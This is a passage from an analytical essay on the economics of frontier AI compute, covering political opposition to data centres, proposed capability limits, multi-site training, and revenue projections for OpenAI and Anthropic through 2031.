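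Local opposition to data centres has reached national politics. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, in an election where many candidates ran against data centres, according to Understanding AI. Goldman Sachs sees only limited risk to AI investment from the result, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). That seems reasonable for 2027, because work has mostly started on that year's sites. When a town bans data centres, the developer usually builds elsewhere, but a national law would be much harder to avoid.

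Companies might also agree to slow down. OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a shared measure for limits on model capability. Mowshowitz objects that it captures only pretraining and that the score depends on how text is split into tokens. Such limits would restrict the largest training runs more than total spending, since companies would still need chips to serve customers. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, has not reduced its computing commitments.

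### What could sustain it

Even on a flat budget, computing power would keep growing by about half each year because chips are getting cheaper, but that is less than the fivefold increase some developers expect. If capital spending stopped growing in 2028 but training runs kept growing, a single run would need more than a quarter of the world's AI chips by mid-2030, compared with 14% if chip sales kept growing at their present rate.

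Training across multiple sites would ease the power problem, because a company could spread 9 GW over several grids. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 this way. If companies did this for their largest runs, the price of the largest single cluster would no longer be a good guide to the cost of the largest run. But splitting a run requires moving data between sites, which the draft SL5 security standard would severely restrict.

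Revenue matters more than either. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $105 billion in August 2026. Cloud companies are growing quickly too, with Google Cloud's revenue doubling in the year to the third quarter.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion. Four more quarters at $17 billion would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $70 billion it has to pay over the same period. If revenue instead kept growing by 47% a quarter, the four quarters would bring in about $200 billion. Rubio-Licht attributes Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the third quarter largely to computing, but its operating loss was $0.6 billion, so nearly all of the net loss must have come from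 items outside its operations. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Cheaper competitors could slow revenue growth further. In a September survey of 200 companies, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) accounted for more than a third of the AI tokens they used, up from 23% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026). These models also need chips, but their providers earn less per token, which leaves less money for the next frontier model.

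You and Bye start with the natural assumption, before considering how 2026's rapid growth should change it, that the two companies' revenue growth will slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and then to 20–30%. If each of the first three stages lasts a year and growth then stays at 25%, revenue will reach about $1.5 trillion a year by mid-2031. At Bernstein's prices and Epoch AI's capital recovery factors, JPMorgan's 151 GW would cost about $1.6 trillion a year to own and run, so the two companies could in principle pay for nearly all of it. But if growth skips the threefold year and starts at twofold, their revenue in 2031 would be only about $0.6 trillion, and Google, Meta and the cloud companies' other customers would have to pay the remaining $1 trillion a year.
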